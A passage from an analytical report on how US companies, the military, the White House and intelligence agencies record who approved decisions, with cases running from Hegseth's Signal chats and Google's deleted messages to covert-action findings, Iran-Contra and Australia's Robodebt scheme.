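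Keeping the manual unpublished also makes outside scrutiny harder. A lawyer or legislator checking whether the Pentagon followed its own procedure at Minab could compare the strike only with the 2018 edition, which the Pentagon had replaced at least once before the war.

### Written reasons for refusing counter-drone weapons

Another recent Pentagon policy requires officials to give written reasons for refusals. The memo, which Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 and which was announced on 2 October, is meant to speed up the use of systems that detect, jam or shoot down drones. Some of these systems select their targets automatically. An exemption in Directive 3000.09 can cover such a system when an operator supervises it and it defends a base against a drone attack, so the approvals covered by the memo may be the main ones it gets.

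An official who refuses a request to use a counter-drone system must send a signed explanation to the task force JIATF-401, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. If an official takes more than 30 days to decide, the requester must tell the secretary's office. The department's announcement, which the St Kitts Nevis Observer reproduced, mentions no equivalent duty to explain an approval. Other rules may require officials to document approvals, and the memo leaves the existing rules on operational use in place.

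Under the memo, officials must use another service's existing documentation if that service has already cleared the same system or use. They must also give interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when tests suggest that the risk is low or manageable, so that operators can start while others finish the longer-term paperwork. The danger is that officials keep renewing an interim approval and forget the missing paperwork, or that several bases rely on one test report when the test conditions matched only those at the first base.

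According to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026), a corrected copy of the memo dated 5 November tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". Making officials justify refusals is sound because drones have repeatedly flown over US bases, and an official who refuses or fails to respond could otherwise leave troops exposed without answering for it. But the rule also gives officials an incentive to approve, since a refusal now means extra work and scrutiny from superiors. If a system then brought down a civilian aircraft, investigators might find signed explanations from the officials who had refused to use it elsewhere, but none from the official who had approved it.

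The people who hold these powers may also change. Hegseth plans an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters by October 2027. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to a planning memo of 30 November, without legislation the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). Each delegation would need its own dated record to show that an officer who signed an approval had the power to give it.

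## How corporate and military record-keeping differ

US federal agencies, including the Department of Defense, have a general legal duty to document their decisions, while companies can mostly choose what to record. This partly supports the reputation of armed forces for writing everything down and of technology companies for settling things in chats. But a company that is sued must disclose files to its opponent, whereas a military command can often keep its files secret. The table gives the main differences under US law.

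| | US company | US military and other federal agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to create a record | Minutes of board and shareholder meetings; few general duties below the board | Adequate documentation of decisions, including oral ones |
| One named approver | Rarely required; often a committee or "the company" | Often, through orders, delegations and command posts |
| Retention | Mostly the company's own policy, until it expects a lawsuit or investigation | Schedules approved by the National Archives |
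| Holder | The company, its lawyers and its software suppliers | The agency, then the National Archives if the record is permanent |
| Who can inspect | Shareholders, for a short list of documents; opponents in court; regulators | Inspectors general, Congress and courts; the public, except for exempt material such as classified files |
| Penalty for destruction | Up to 20 years in prison if the aim was to obstruct a federal matter; court sanctions | The same 20 years; up to three years and loss of office for wilfully destroying filed records; discipline |
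| Usual failures | Auto-deleted chats, sparse minutes, overuse of legal privilege | Private messaging apps, excessive secrecy, approvals without reasons |

### Minutes, orders and the duty to monitor

Delaware law governs the internal affairs of most large US companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm. It requires each company to have an officer who records the proceedings of board meetings. The minutes usually show who attended and what the board decided, but rarely each director's reasons. Staff make most decisions about an AI model, and those decisions never reach the board.

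Directors have a further reason to keep good minutes. In *In re Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery, which specialises in company disputes, held that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that tells them whether the company is obeying the law. Directors breach this duty if they never try to set one up, or if they set one up and knowingly ignore it. Shareholders who sue over a breach have to show bad faith, so these claims are hard to win.

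After Blue Bell ice cream caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people, a shareholder obtained the board's minutes and found no regular discussion of food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholder's case proceed, accepting the gap as a sign that the board had no system for monitoring its most important risk. The Court of Chancery allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors in 2021, after two crashes of the 737 MAX.

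By the same reasoning, the board of an AI developer would be wise to record how it monitors dangerous internal deployments. But Caremark claims usually depend on a breach of the law. In 2022 the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major hack, partly because the shareholders had not alleged that the directors let the company break the law. Few laws yet restrict internal deployment, so a developer's directors may face little risk of Caremark liability.

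The military has a wider duty to create records than companies do, and the Pentagon's definition of a record includes material from wartime operations. A commander can give a lawful order orally, but staff normally confirm it in writing or enter it in a log.

Under the law of war, a commander can also be responsible for crimes that subordinates committed without orders. The International Criminal Court's statute, which the United States has not joined, holds military commanders responsible if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. On paper, this standard is stricter than Delaware's, because a commander can be liable without bad faith. But it covers only crimes, so an honest mistake about a target may fall outside it. It also does not require a record of who approved the software that proposed the target.

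### What outsiders can demand

Section 220 of Delaware's company law lets shareholders inspect certain records for a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing. A company that did business informally used to risk a wider inspection. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court ruled that an investor in Palantir could see emails about changes to an investors' agreement, because the company had handled the matter largely by email.

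An amendment of March 2025 limits most shareholder requests to formal documents, including board minutes, the materials given to directors and annual accounts. If the minutes do not exist, the court can order the company to produce the nearest equivalent. To see anything else, a shareholder must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are essential. Records of an internal deployment approved by a staff committee will usually fall outside the list unless someone reported the deployment to the board.

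A party to a lawsuit can demand much more, including emails, chats and sworn testimony. The disputed review of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo became public this way. A company can still use legal privilege to withhold confidential communications in which staff seek or receive legal advice, but privilege does not cover the underlying facts. For example, a developer could withhold a lawyer's memo on whether a model needed a safety review, but a witness would have to say whether the review took place.

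Cleared inspectors and legislators can read a classified file, but a privileged memo generally stays hidden from everyone outside the company. Under Executive Order 13526, classified records are also due for automatic declassification after 25 years unless officials act to keep them secret. Privilege has no such time limit, and after 25 years the company may have lawfully destroyed the memo.

### Google's auto-deleted chats

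A company must preserve relevant records once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. It usually issues a litigation hold, which tells staff to stop deleting them. Before then, it can generally delete records unless a specific retention rule applies.

For years, Google's internal chat tool deleted one-to-one messages after 24 hours unless an employee turned chat history on. In August 2020, Epic Games sued Google over its app store. Google told the relevant employees to preserve chats about the case, but it left them to decide which chats those were and to change the setting themselves, and it did not check whether they had.

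James Donato, the federal judge in San Francisco who heard the case, found in March 2023 that Google had failed to preserve evidence and had intended to keep it from its opponents. He later told the jury it could assume the lost chats would have hurt Google's case. The jury found for Epic that December, though nobody can tell how much the missing chats contributed. Google had argued that its steps to preserve evidence were reasonable, and in February 2023 it said it would automatically keep the chats of employees under a legal hold.

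Two other judges criticised Google without punishing it. Amit Mehta, who heard the government's case over Google's search business, wrote in August 2024 that he was "taken aback" by how far the company went to avoid a paper trail. In April 2025 Leonie Brinkema, ruling on Google's advertising business, thought that the company's handling of evidence and misuse of legal privilege might well merit sanctions. Neither judge saw a need for a penalty, because both had found against Google on the evidence that survived.

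An AI developer could lose the record of an approval in the same way. If a manager's chat message allowing an agent to start training runs disappears the next day, the record is gone long before anyone has a reason to sue, and probably nobody has broken the law. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after Enron's auditor shredded documents, makes it a crime to destroy records in order to obstruct a federal investigation, even one that has not yet begun. Prosecutors have to prove that purpose, which is difficult if the company set the deletion timer years earlier.

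### Hegseth's Signal messages

On 15 March 2025, about two hours before US forces struck Houthi fighters in Yemen, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth used his personal phone to send the launch and strike times to a group on Signal, a commercial messaging app. The group had 19 members, including a journalist from The Atlantic whom an official had added by mistake.

DoD Office of Inspector General (2025), a report by the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that Hegseth had broken the department's messaging rules and federal record-keeping law. An official who uses a private account for government business must copy each record to an official account, or forward it there within 20 days. On 27 March, staff took screenshots of the chat from Hegseth's phone, but many messages were already gone because a participant had set them to delete automatically.

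Hegseth declined an interview, and his office would not give investigators the phone. The White House had compiled a fuller version from participants' phones and public sources and emailed it to the Pentagon, but the department refused to give investigators a copy because it had not created the document. They therefore had to rely on the transcript in The Atlantic.

In that transcript, one participant recalls the president giving a "green light". A formal order for the strikes may well exist elsewhere, but a recollection in a disappearing chat would be poor evidence of what the president approved.

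The military's formal system kept better records of the same operation. The commander in charge of the strikes sent four classified emails to senior leaders, and investigators matched Hegseth's message to the first, which contained an identical phrase. They established what Hegseth had known and when because the commander had used the proper channel.

The watchdog's report also describes an authorisation that seems to have left no record at the time. In a statement he wrote four months later, in July, Hegseth said he had decided, "in my sole discretion", that the details did not need classification or that he could safely declassify them. The watchdog accepted that he had this power. But the rules call for markings that show who declassified a document, and an official at the command knew of no request to declassify the emails.

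A Pentagon lawyer blamed the lost messages on Hegseth's heavy work and travel schedule and questioned the accuracy of The Atlantic's transcript, but supplied no documents to support either point. Hegseth's spokesman called the watchdog's report a "TOTAL exoneration", which Defense One (2025) contrasts with the report's findings. The watchdog had not tried to determine whether anyone committed a crime. Under the records law, an official can be disciplined for a breach if their supervisor, in Hegseth's case the president, finds that it was intentional.

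The Defense Department's problems with Signal went beyond a single lapse. News From The States reports that eight officials told investigators Hegseth had created several groups in which he and others allegedly discussed official business. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policy and Oversight Reports* (2025) reviewed seven earlier reports on messaging and related security failures across the department. Of their 48 recommendations, 22 were still open.

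Some staff had turned to private apps because the department had not given them suitable equipment. US Air Force personnel in Romania, for example, did so when tracking military supplies for Ukraine. Training alone would not help them. The watchdog also recommended official tools that let staff share information on mobile devices and with outsiders, which would remove one of the stronger reasons for using Signal.

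### When an AI prompt is a government record

An official who asks a chatbot for help with a decision does not necessarily create a federal record. Under the National Archives memo on AI of 21 August 2026, prompts and outputs are more likely to be records if the agency relied on them in a decision, circulated them, used them for official business or put them into its own systems (GovExec, *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, 2026).

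A prompt that an employee saves in an agency system and sends to colleagues would probably count as a record. A query whose answer nobody used probably would not, and neither would a chat history kept only to refresh the employee's memory. Text that stays on a supplier's platform, such as ChatGPT or Claude, may not have reached the agency at all. An agency's routine log of its staff's AI use is not automatically a record, but it becomes one if the agency extracts it for an investigation.

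This is sensible for trivial uses, such as shortening an email, but it works less well for tracing responsibility, because an unused answer can matter later. Suppose an analyst asks a model twice whether a building is a barracks, gets "no" and then "yes", and passes on only the second answer. The first might never become a record, although it would show that the analyst had a reason for doubt. Each agency decides which materials qualify as records.

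An agency can destroy a "transitory" record, one it needs for less than 180 days, as soon as it no longer needs it, and an "intermediary" record once staff have used it to create a later one. Commercial AI software is generally not a record, so an agency would have to note the model version separately. The memo covers only the Federal Records Act, so if someone sues, a court may still require the agency to preserve prompts that it could delete under the memo.

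The US Army seems to take a stricter approach. Its guidance makes the owners of AI systems responsible for capturing and managing the records these systems generate, including prompts and AI-written content (U.S. Army, 2025). The Army also warns that people could use the same tools to evade records rules on a large scale. Making the owner responsible is safer than relying on each user, as Google's chats show.

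### The White House and its AI chats

The president and White House staff come under a separate law, the Presidential Records Act of 1978. Congress passed it after the Watergate scandal to make records of their official work public property. The National Archives takes custody of the records when a president leaves office.

On 1 April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Act unconstitutional and said the president need not comply with it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Authority to Regulate Presidential Recordkeeping*. The White House counsel then issued replacement guidance for staff. *Judge halts White House's rollback of presidential records-retention policies* (Polantz and Sneed, 2026) reports that the guidance covered only emails and text messages and did not mention the president's own records. John Bates, a federal judge in Washington, said the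 guidance appeared to leave out disappearing messages such as Signal chats.

On 20 May Bates ordered White House staff, including the National Security Council, to follow the Act, which he considered likely constitutional. CBS News' *Judge orders White House staff to comply with presidential records law* notes that the order does not cover President Trump or Vice President Vance. That leaves out some of the records Bates was most concerned about. Law&Crime's *Judge blocks trump admin from completely disregarding Presidential Records Act* reports that he saw a substantial risk to records made on personal devices, records created by the president or vice president, and records the president discards.

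An appeals court heard the case on 16 October. The administration argues that keeping every record is a burden and could stop advisers from speaking frankly, according to KJZZ's *Do Americans own the president's papers?* (2026). This argument has some merit, but the Act already lets a president keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years after leaving office. John Bellinger, a former legal adviser to the National Security Council, told KJZZ that a written document is often the only record of what a president and a foreign leader said to each other. The judges pressed the administration's lawyer to say where the president's power over such documents would end, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Questions Trump Records Ownership Claim*. No ruling has been found.

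The case matters for AI because the president reportedly uses AI for official business. In October 2026 Jamie Raskin and Robert Garcia, the senior Democrats on the House judiciary and oversight committees, wrote to Trump about reports that he had "spent hours" talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, in December 2025. He had reportedly asked it how Venezuelans would respond to the capture of Nicolás Maduro. US forces captured Maduro in January 2026.

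FedScoop's *Trump’s AI use to inform military operations questioned by House duo* reports that two House members asked for a closed-door briefing by 11 November. They asked how long the White House keeps AI prompts and outputs, what terms its supplier contracts contain, how it detects breaches of its rules, and how it secures data and controls access to it. They also asked about past incidents involving chatbots. As members of the minority party, they could not issue a subpoena on their own if the White House refused.

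Raskin and Garcia argue that the Presidential Records Act covers these prompts and outputs. They are probably right if the president was seeking advice on official duties. But Bates's order does not bind Trump, and the National Archives memo does not apply to presidential records. If the conversation took place on Musk's phone or account, xAI may hold the only copy. That copy could show what the president had been told about the raid's likely consequences, which bears on whether he could later plead ignorance, but it would not show who authorised the raid.

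### Whether armed forces keep better records

The military usually has better records than AI developers of who approved a decision. Its orders and delegations link decisions to particular posts, while a developer's published account may attribute the same kind of decision to "we". A federal agency that writes nothing down is also more likely than a developer to be breaking the law. But investigators need to know more than who approved a decision, and they first have to obtain the records.

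It can seem easier to find out what an approver knew at a company than in the military. Epic, a private company with no security clearance, was able to force Google to hand over internal messages and to show a jury that others were missing, while the Pentagon's own inspector general could not get the defense secretary's phone. But a company's opponent needs grounds to sue and enough money to continue the case, and a settlement can end it before anyone testifies.

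These examples are a poor basis for ranking corporate and military record-keeping in general, because they come from disputes large enough to attract judges, journalists or inspectors. Outsiders rarely see routine approvals at either kind of organisation. The US examples are also a weak guide to armed forces that have no equivalent of the Federal Records Act.

Suppose the pharmacist in the opening example lived in the United States and a federal agency had watched her. Once she learned that the tool had confused her with a cousin, she might sue the agency, the contractor and the AI developer.

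The developer would have had no general duty to record who approved the sale. If its staff approved it in a chat that deleted itself after a day, the record would have been deleted before anyone began following her. Any surviving emails could come out in the lawsuit, along with the contractor's messages about switching to a newer model, though both companies could withhold their lawyers' advice. The developer's shareholders could ask for its board minutes, but these would probably not mention a single sale.

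The agency should have documented its decision to use the tool for ranking people and the order to follow the pharmacist. The ranking of 4,000 people would probably be a federal record too, because officials relied on it. But the agency might classify the ranking as an intermediary record and delete it after drawing up the list of 60 people to watch. The pharmacist could then see her name on the list if a judge allowed it, but nobody could compare her score with her cousin's.

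Military files are more likely than corporate ones to name the person who approved an AI tool. They are also more likely to be classified, and the government can ask a court to exclude them as state secrets. An inspector general can read them and tell Congress what went wrong. But if an officer gave the approval on Signal and never forwarded it, the inspector general would have to ask the officer what the message said.

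## Covert action and the rule that approval must be in writing

Hegseth broke record-keeping law when he failed to preserve his Signal messages. For much of the Cold War, by contrast, senior US officials thought it proper to leave no proof that a president had approved a covert action, an operation abroad in which the government means to hide its role. Congress eventually required the president to approve each covert action in a signed document called a presidential finding. It took three attempts over 17 years, including a directive from President Reagan, before the law explicitly required the finding to be in writing.

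### How plausible deniability worked

Plausible deniability was first meant to hide the United States' role in covert operations, not the president's. In June 1948 the National Security Council (NSC), which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, issued directive NSC 10/2. The directive put the CIA in charge of covert operations such as propaganda, sabotage and aid to resistance movements. According to the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, the CIA had to plan these operations so that the government could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were discovered.

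Officials later applied the same idea inside the government, to protect the president and senior advisers from knowledge they might have to answer for. One method was to put a committee between the president and the CIA. From 1955, an NSC subcommittee known as the Special Group approved covert programmes, and its chairman usually decided which ones the president needed to consider. A Senate inquiry described the group as a "circuit breaker" for presidents.

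The group saw only part of the CIA's work. Until 1963 the CIA's director decided which projects to submit to it. The group then adopted informal criteria such as risk and cost, and the CIA set a threshold of $25,000. According to a 1976 Senate estimate cited by the U.S. State Department, the group and its successors individually considered only 14% of the several thousand projects the CIA had undertaken since 1961. The rest were supposedly cheap and low-risk.

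Officials also avoided explicit language and written records. A CIA guide to assassination, kept with the training files for the 1954 coup in Guatemala, advised against ever writing down or recording an instruction to kill. Richard Bissell, who ran the CIA's covert operations until early 1962, testified that deniability required euphemism when speaking to presidents. The president had to understand the plan from what he heard and still be able to deny having heard it. If he missed the hint, he had not approved the plan, and nobody could prove afterwards whether he had understood.

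### The Church Committee's search for an approver

In 1975 a Senate committee chaired by Frank Church tried to find out who had approved CIA plots against foreign leaders. Its report, *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), draws on over 8,000 pages of sworn testimony from more than 75 witnesses, and on files from the CIA, the White House and presidential libraries. The Ford White House pressed the committee not to publish it, according to the National Security Archive.

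The committee asked whether policymakers had authorised or known about the plots, and whether the CIA officers who ran them believed they had approval. Its answers differed in each of the five cases.

| Target | What the committee found about approval | What remained uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Patrice Lumumba, Congo | CIA director Allen Dulles authorised a plot to kill him | Whether President Eisenhower had ordered it |
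| Fidel Castro, Cuba | The CIA's head of covert operations authorised the plots, and Dulles probably did too | Whether any president knew |
| Rafael Trujillo, Dominican Republic | Senior officials backed his overthrow; President Kennedy knew by early May 1961 that the plotters meant to kill him | When other senior policymakers learned of this, and what Kennedy's last cable meant |
| Ngo Dinh Diem, South Vietnam | US officials supported the coup, but none authorised the killing | Little about approval |
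| General René Schneider, Chile | No US official authorised the killing | Whether the White House knew of the plan to kidnap him |

The committee found more documents from the time than it had expected, but they rarely settled the question. Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson were dead, as were other senior officials, and the survivors' memories had faded. Some witnesses could only reconstruct events from the papers they were shown. The CIA had investigated three of the cases in 1967 and written a report, but Richard Helms, then its director, had ordered staff to destroy the working papers. The committee noted, in fairness to Helms, that he had also commissioned the report and preserved it.

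The case against Eisenhower was the strongest. Robert Johnson, an NSC staff member, testified that he had understood the president to order Lumumba's assassination at a meeting in August 1960. Others who attended recalled no such order, and the NSC's records were unclear. A week later the Special Group agreed not to rule out any activity that might help in "getting rid of" Lumumba. The next day Dulles cabled the CIA's station in the Congo that Lumumba's "removal" was considered an urgent objective "in high quarters". The CIA sent poison, which nobody used, and Lumumba's Congolese rivals killed him the following January. The committee thought it reasonable to infer that Eisenhower had authorised the plot, but did not consider the evidence strong enough for a formal finding against him.

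In the Castro case, officials disagreed about what their own words had meant. Many working papers referred to plans to "dispose of" or "knock off" Castro. John McCone, who succeeded Dulles as director, wrote in 1967 that such phrases meant replacing the Cuban government. Helms, who ran covert operations under McCone, had understood them as authority to kill.

William Harvey, who ran a plot that relied on American gangsters, told the committee it was "completely authorized at every appropriate level", but said he did not personally know who had given that authority, when, or in what words. Bissell assumed that Dulles had told Eisenhower and Kennedy about the plot in a roundabout way. Helms testified that the doctrine of plausible denial forbade such private conversations. Each man could sincerely believe the plot had approval because he assumed someone else had obtained it.

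Officials discussed killing Cuban leaders at a meeting in August 1962, and McCone later said he had made clear that the subject was off limits. Harvey seems to have been unsure whether McCone objected to assassination or only to putting it in writing. A short written order from McCone would have removed the doubt. The CIA had no written ban on assassination until Helms issued one in 1972.

Gaps in the files are also hard to interpret. In 1970 President Nixon told the CIA to prevent Salvador Allende from becoming president of Chile, and not to consult the committee that normally reviewed covert action. CIA files contain several memos on contacts with the White House between 15 September and 15 October, but none of substance from the following week, before Chilean plotters shot General René Schneider in a failed kidnapping. One official's calendar shows at least one White House contact that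 week. The Senate committee that later investigated thought the CIA might have stopped consulting the White House, but CIA officers might equally have continued the consultations and stopped writing memos about them.

The Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions* describes the system of command as "so inherently ambiguous" that it was uncertain who had known of the assassination plots or authorised them. Either CIA officers had acted without presidential approval, or a president had approved and the system had hidden it. The committee found both possibilities alarming and could not determine which was true.

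The Church Committee nevertheless held each president ultimately responsible for what happened during his administration, because he should have known. This comes close to blaming whoever was at the top, an approach Thompson rejected. But the committee also criticised Bissell, Helms and Harvey individually for failing to tell their superiors, and senior policymakers for giving vague instructions and not asking questions. This divided the blame more fairly and did not require the committee to prove a secret order.

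### Hughes–Ryan and the weakness Iran–Contra exposed

Congress passed the Hughes–Ryan Amendment in 1974, before the committee reported. It barred the CIA from spending money on an operation abroad, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found that the operation was important to national security. The president also had to report the operation to the relevant committees of Congress "in a timely fashion". A president could no longer lawfully leave the decision to a committee and deny all knowledge of it. But the amendment did not require the finding to be in writing or set a deadline for telling Congress.

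These omissions mattered in the Iran–Contra affair. From August 1985 the Reagan administration took part in secret arms sales to Iran, partly to win the release of American hostages in Lebanon, and staff later diverted some of the proceeds to the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The encyclopedia entry *Iran-Contra Affair* says Reagan authorised the first sales, made through Israel, by "oral" findings. But the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that Reagan told the Tower Commission, the inquiry he had appointed, that he had approved the first Israeli shipments, then that he had not, and finally that he did not know. His top advisers also disagreed with one another.

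A second approval was in writing, but came after the operation it covered. In November 1985 the CIA helped ship HAWK anti-aircraft missiles to Iran without a written finding. The agency then asked for one to cover the shipment, and Reagan signed it on 5 December. John Poindexter, his national security adviser, had the original kept in a safe at the NSC. Contrary to normal practice, nobody made copies, so the CIA did not receive one.

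Almost a year later, as the arms sales were becoming public, Poindexter tore up the finding because it suggested that the government had simply traded arms for hostages, and he feared it would embarrass the president. In testimony published by Brown University, he said he had reread the document shortly before destroying it. Reagan did not recall signing it. Because the original was gone, investigators had to rely heavily on Poindexter's account.

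Whether the CIA had broken the law was also in dispute. Congressional staff concluded that it had, because the law required the president to authorise covert actions in writing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Casey Misled Panel on Iran, Report Claims*. The operative words of Hughes–Ryan do not mention writing, so that conclusion is less secure if it rested on the amendment alone. But they require the finding before the money is spent, so the December finding was a poor defence in any case.

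In January 1986 Reagan signed a third finding, for further missile transfers. This one was in writing and came before the transfers it approved, but he later claimed never to have read it.

The best evidence of what NSC staff had been doing came from backup copies of messages they thought they had erased from PROFS, their internal message system. The White House computer kept these copies for at least a month or two, the Los Angeles Times (1987) reported that February. The Tower Commission's report cites hundreds of the exchanges, including detailed discussions between Poindexter, his aide Oliver North and others, according to a later article in the Los Angeles Times (1987). The backup system was designed to protect against a catastrophe at the main computer, not to hold officials to account. Like Clearview's count of police searches, it held a record that was out of reach of the people under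 investigation.

Other evidence took years to find. The Office of Independent Counsel's *Part VIII Officers of the Department of Defense* identifies the daily notes of Caspar Weinberger, the defence secretary, as the most important new evidence on the Pentagon's role. Earlier inquiries had not received the notes, which showed that he and other senior officials had known much more about the arms sales than they had admitted. A grand jury indicted Weinberger in 1992, but President George H. W. Bush pardoned him before the trial.

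Neither the messages nor the notes could replace a reliable record of the president's own decisions. Reagan may never have made a decision about diverting money to the contras. Poindexter testified that he deliberately did not ask Reagan, so that the president could deny knowledge if the story leaked. Thompson's test does not excuse someone who arranged to be ignorant, but by Poindexter's account, a subordinate arranged the president's ignorance for him. If so, Reagan's responsibility depends on whether he encouraged his staff to work this way or supervised them negligently.

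### What the 1991 Act requires

Reagan responded in 1987 with a directive that required written findings and prohibited retroactive ones, according to the Congressional Research Service (2006). Another president could have withdrawn the directive, but in August 1991 Congress put similar rules into law through the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 1991. The rules are now in the U.S. Code under *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*, and each of the main provisions addresses a failure in the Iran–Contra affair.

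A finding must be in writing. If the president has to act before anyone can prepare one, the decision can be oral, but someone must record it in writing at the time, and a full finding must follow within 48 hours. A finding cannot approve anything that has already happened, except action taken within those 48 hours, so Reagan's finding of 5 December would break this rule.

The finding must also list every government agency that will fund the action or take a significant part in it, and indicate whether outsiders, such as a foreign government, will do so. The finding cannot authorise a breach of the Constitution or any statute. The president must normally report it in writing to the congressional intelligence committees before the action starts, and the chair of each committee must receive a signed copy, so tearing up the White House's copy today would not destroy the only one.

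A companion provision bars every federal agency, not just the CIA, from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. Officials who control budgets therefore have a reason to ask whether the finding exists.

The rule's main achievement is that a missing approval document now counts against the people running a covert operation. In 1960 a CIA officer who read in a cable that Lumumba's removal was a priority "in high quarters" could reasonably suppose the president had approved it and deliberately left no record. An officer who receives such a cable now should ask for the president's written finding, and if there is none, the operation is unlawful. The government can still deny its role to other countries, since findings are almost always classified, but the president can no longer lawfully conceal the approval from all of Congress indefinitely.

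It is hard for outsiders to judge how well presidents comply, because an unlawful operation without a finding would be at least as secret as a lawful one with a finding. The law also does little to help legislators who object to a finding. They can question officials or try to cut off money, but they cannot object publicly without revealing the secret.

### Where the rule stops

The requirement applies only to covert action as the law defines it. The definition excludes operations whose main purpose is to gather intelligence, such as warrantless wiretapping, and "traditional" military activities, a term the statutory section does not define. A secret raid may therefore need a finding if the CIA carries it out but not if the armed forces do. The military has its own orders and legal reviews, but these need not carry the president's signature or reach the intelligence committees before the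 raid. The test does not depend on the technology used. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018), the rule covers cyber capabilities when the government uses them in a covert action.

In extraordinary circumstances affecting vital national interests, the president may also show a finding to only eight legislators: the leaders of both parties in each chamber and the senior members of both parties on the two intelligence committees. The other committee members must be told that the finding exists and given a general description of it. After 180 days, the president must either give them access or explain in writing why the restriction should continue. The president can renew the restriction repeatedly.

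A president who gives no advance notice must inform the committees "in a timely fashion" and explain the delay. Congress kept this vague phrase from 1974 for the cases where a deadline would matter most. The U.S. Code does require the president to keep a record of which legislators received each finding and when, which would help settle a later argument over who in Congress knew.

Some intelligence briefings leave much less of a written record. The Congressional Research Service (2019) reports that observers described some past notifications as oral, often cursory, and limited to committee leaders and one or two senior staff. These notifications appear to have concerned matters other than covert action, which by statute now requires written notice.

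A more serious weakness is the scope of a finding, which must state that the action supports identifiable foreign policy objectives but need not describe each operation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, President George W. Bush issued a finding that covered operations against al-Qaeda. Such a finding can become a blanket approval, like the one Israeli officers described for Lavender's target lists. The Church Committee had warned that subordinates acting on a broad strategy may take steps that policymakers would have refused if asked.

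The president must notify Congress in writing of any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. But the president decides what is significant, after considering factors such as the risk to life, the cost and the likely diplomatic damage, and does not have to issue a new finding for each undertaking.

A finding also does not need an expiry date. Helms and Harvey had argued that they did not need to tell McCone about the gangster plot because his predecessor had approved it, and the Church Committee criticised this kind of "floating" authorisation. The 1991 Act does not require a new president to reaffirm a predecessor's findings.

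The finding also names agencies but does not name the officials within them who choose a target or a method. The Church Committee could trace the Castro plots up to the CIA's head of covert operations, but could not establish whether anyone above him had approved them. By contrast, an investigator who has a finding can see that the president gave approval, but can learn only from the agency's own files who turned that approval into a particular operation.

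## How public inquiries traced responsibility for automated government decisions

Inquiries into automated decisions in civilian government usually find extensive written records, unlike the Church Committee, which could make CIA officers testify but was often looking for orders that nobody had written down. These inquiries have difficulty working out which officials read a warning and who removed it before ministers made the decision.

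### Income averaging in Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used simple arithmetic, not machine learning, to calculate welfare recipients' alleged debts to the government. By law, their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. From 2015 to 2019 the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had declared with figures their employers had given the tax office. If someone did not explain a discrepancy, the department divided the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered, often a whole financial year, and treated the result as the person's actual fortnightly income.

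Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December and then stops work to study. From January to June she earns nothing and correctly claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. Averaging spreads her earnings over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each. If the benefit stops at that level of income, the department concludes that it overpaid her A$500 in each of 13 fortnights. She owes nothing, but the department demands A$6,500 plus a 10% penalty.

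Few recipients earned the steady income that averaging assumes. An expert who analysed government data for the inquiry found that fewer than 3% of youth payment recipients with earnings had a stable income over the year, according to Austaxpolicy. For Newstart, then the main unemployment benefit, the figure was around 5%. In 2014, the department itself had found that just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from manual calculations.

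Staff had reviewed about 20,000 discrepancies a year by hand. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 for its first three financial years alone. According to the inquiry's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), the government refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. A number of people died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

### How the legal advice dropped out

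A second department, Social Services, was responsible for welfare policy. In late 2014 its lawyers advised that a debt calculated by averaging might not be consistent with the law. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) traces that advice through successive drafts.

In January 2015 Social Services sent its objections to Human Services. Mark Withnell, a general manager there, passed them to two colleagues with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". He then removed the references to averaging and to new legislation from a draft brief for ministers. Social Services objected again, and the version sent to ministers on 12 February warned that the measure would need new legislation, though a reader could easily miss that averaging was the reason. Scott Morrison, the social services minister, signed the brief on 20 February and agreed that the departments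 should work on the legal changes.

By 3 March, the proposal written for Cabinet omitted the warning. It made no mention of averaging and listed no legislation as necessary. The final version included the assurance of "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated". Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee approved it on 25 March, along with dozens of other proposals from the same portfolio.

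Robodebt had an authorisation record that included a committee, a date and a cost. The record was misleading because officials went on to run a different scheme from the one it described.

### What the Royal Commission could and could not establish

An Australian royal commission is a government-appointed inquiry that can compel people to testify and produce documents. The Robodebt commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It obtained over 958,000 documents from the government and heard 115 witnesses. It could also obtain Cabinet papers, which are exempt from freedom-of-information law, so it could compare the proposal with its earlier drafts.

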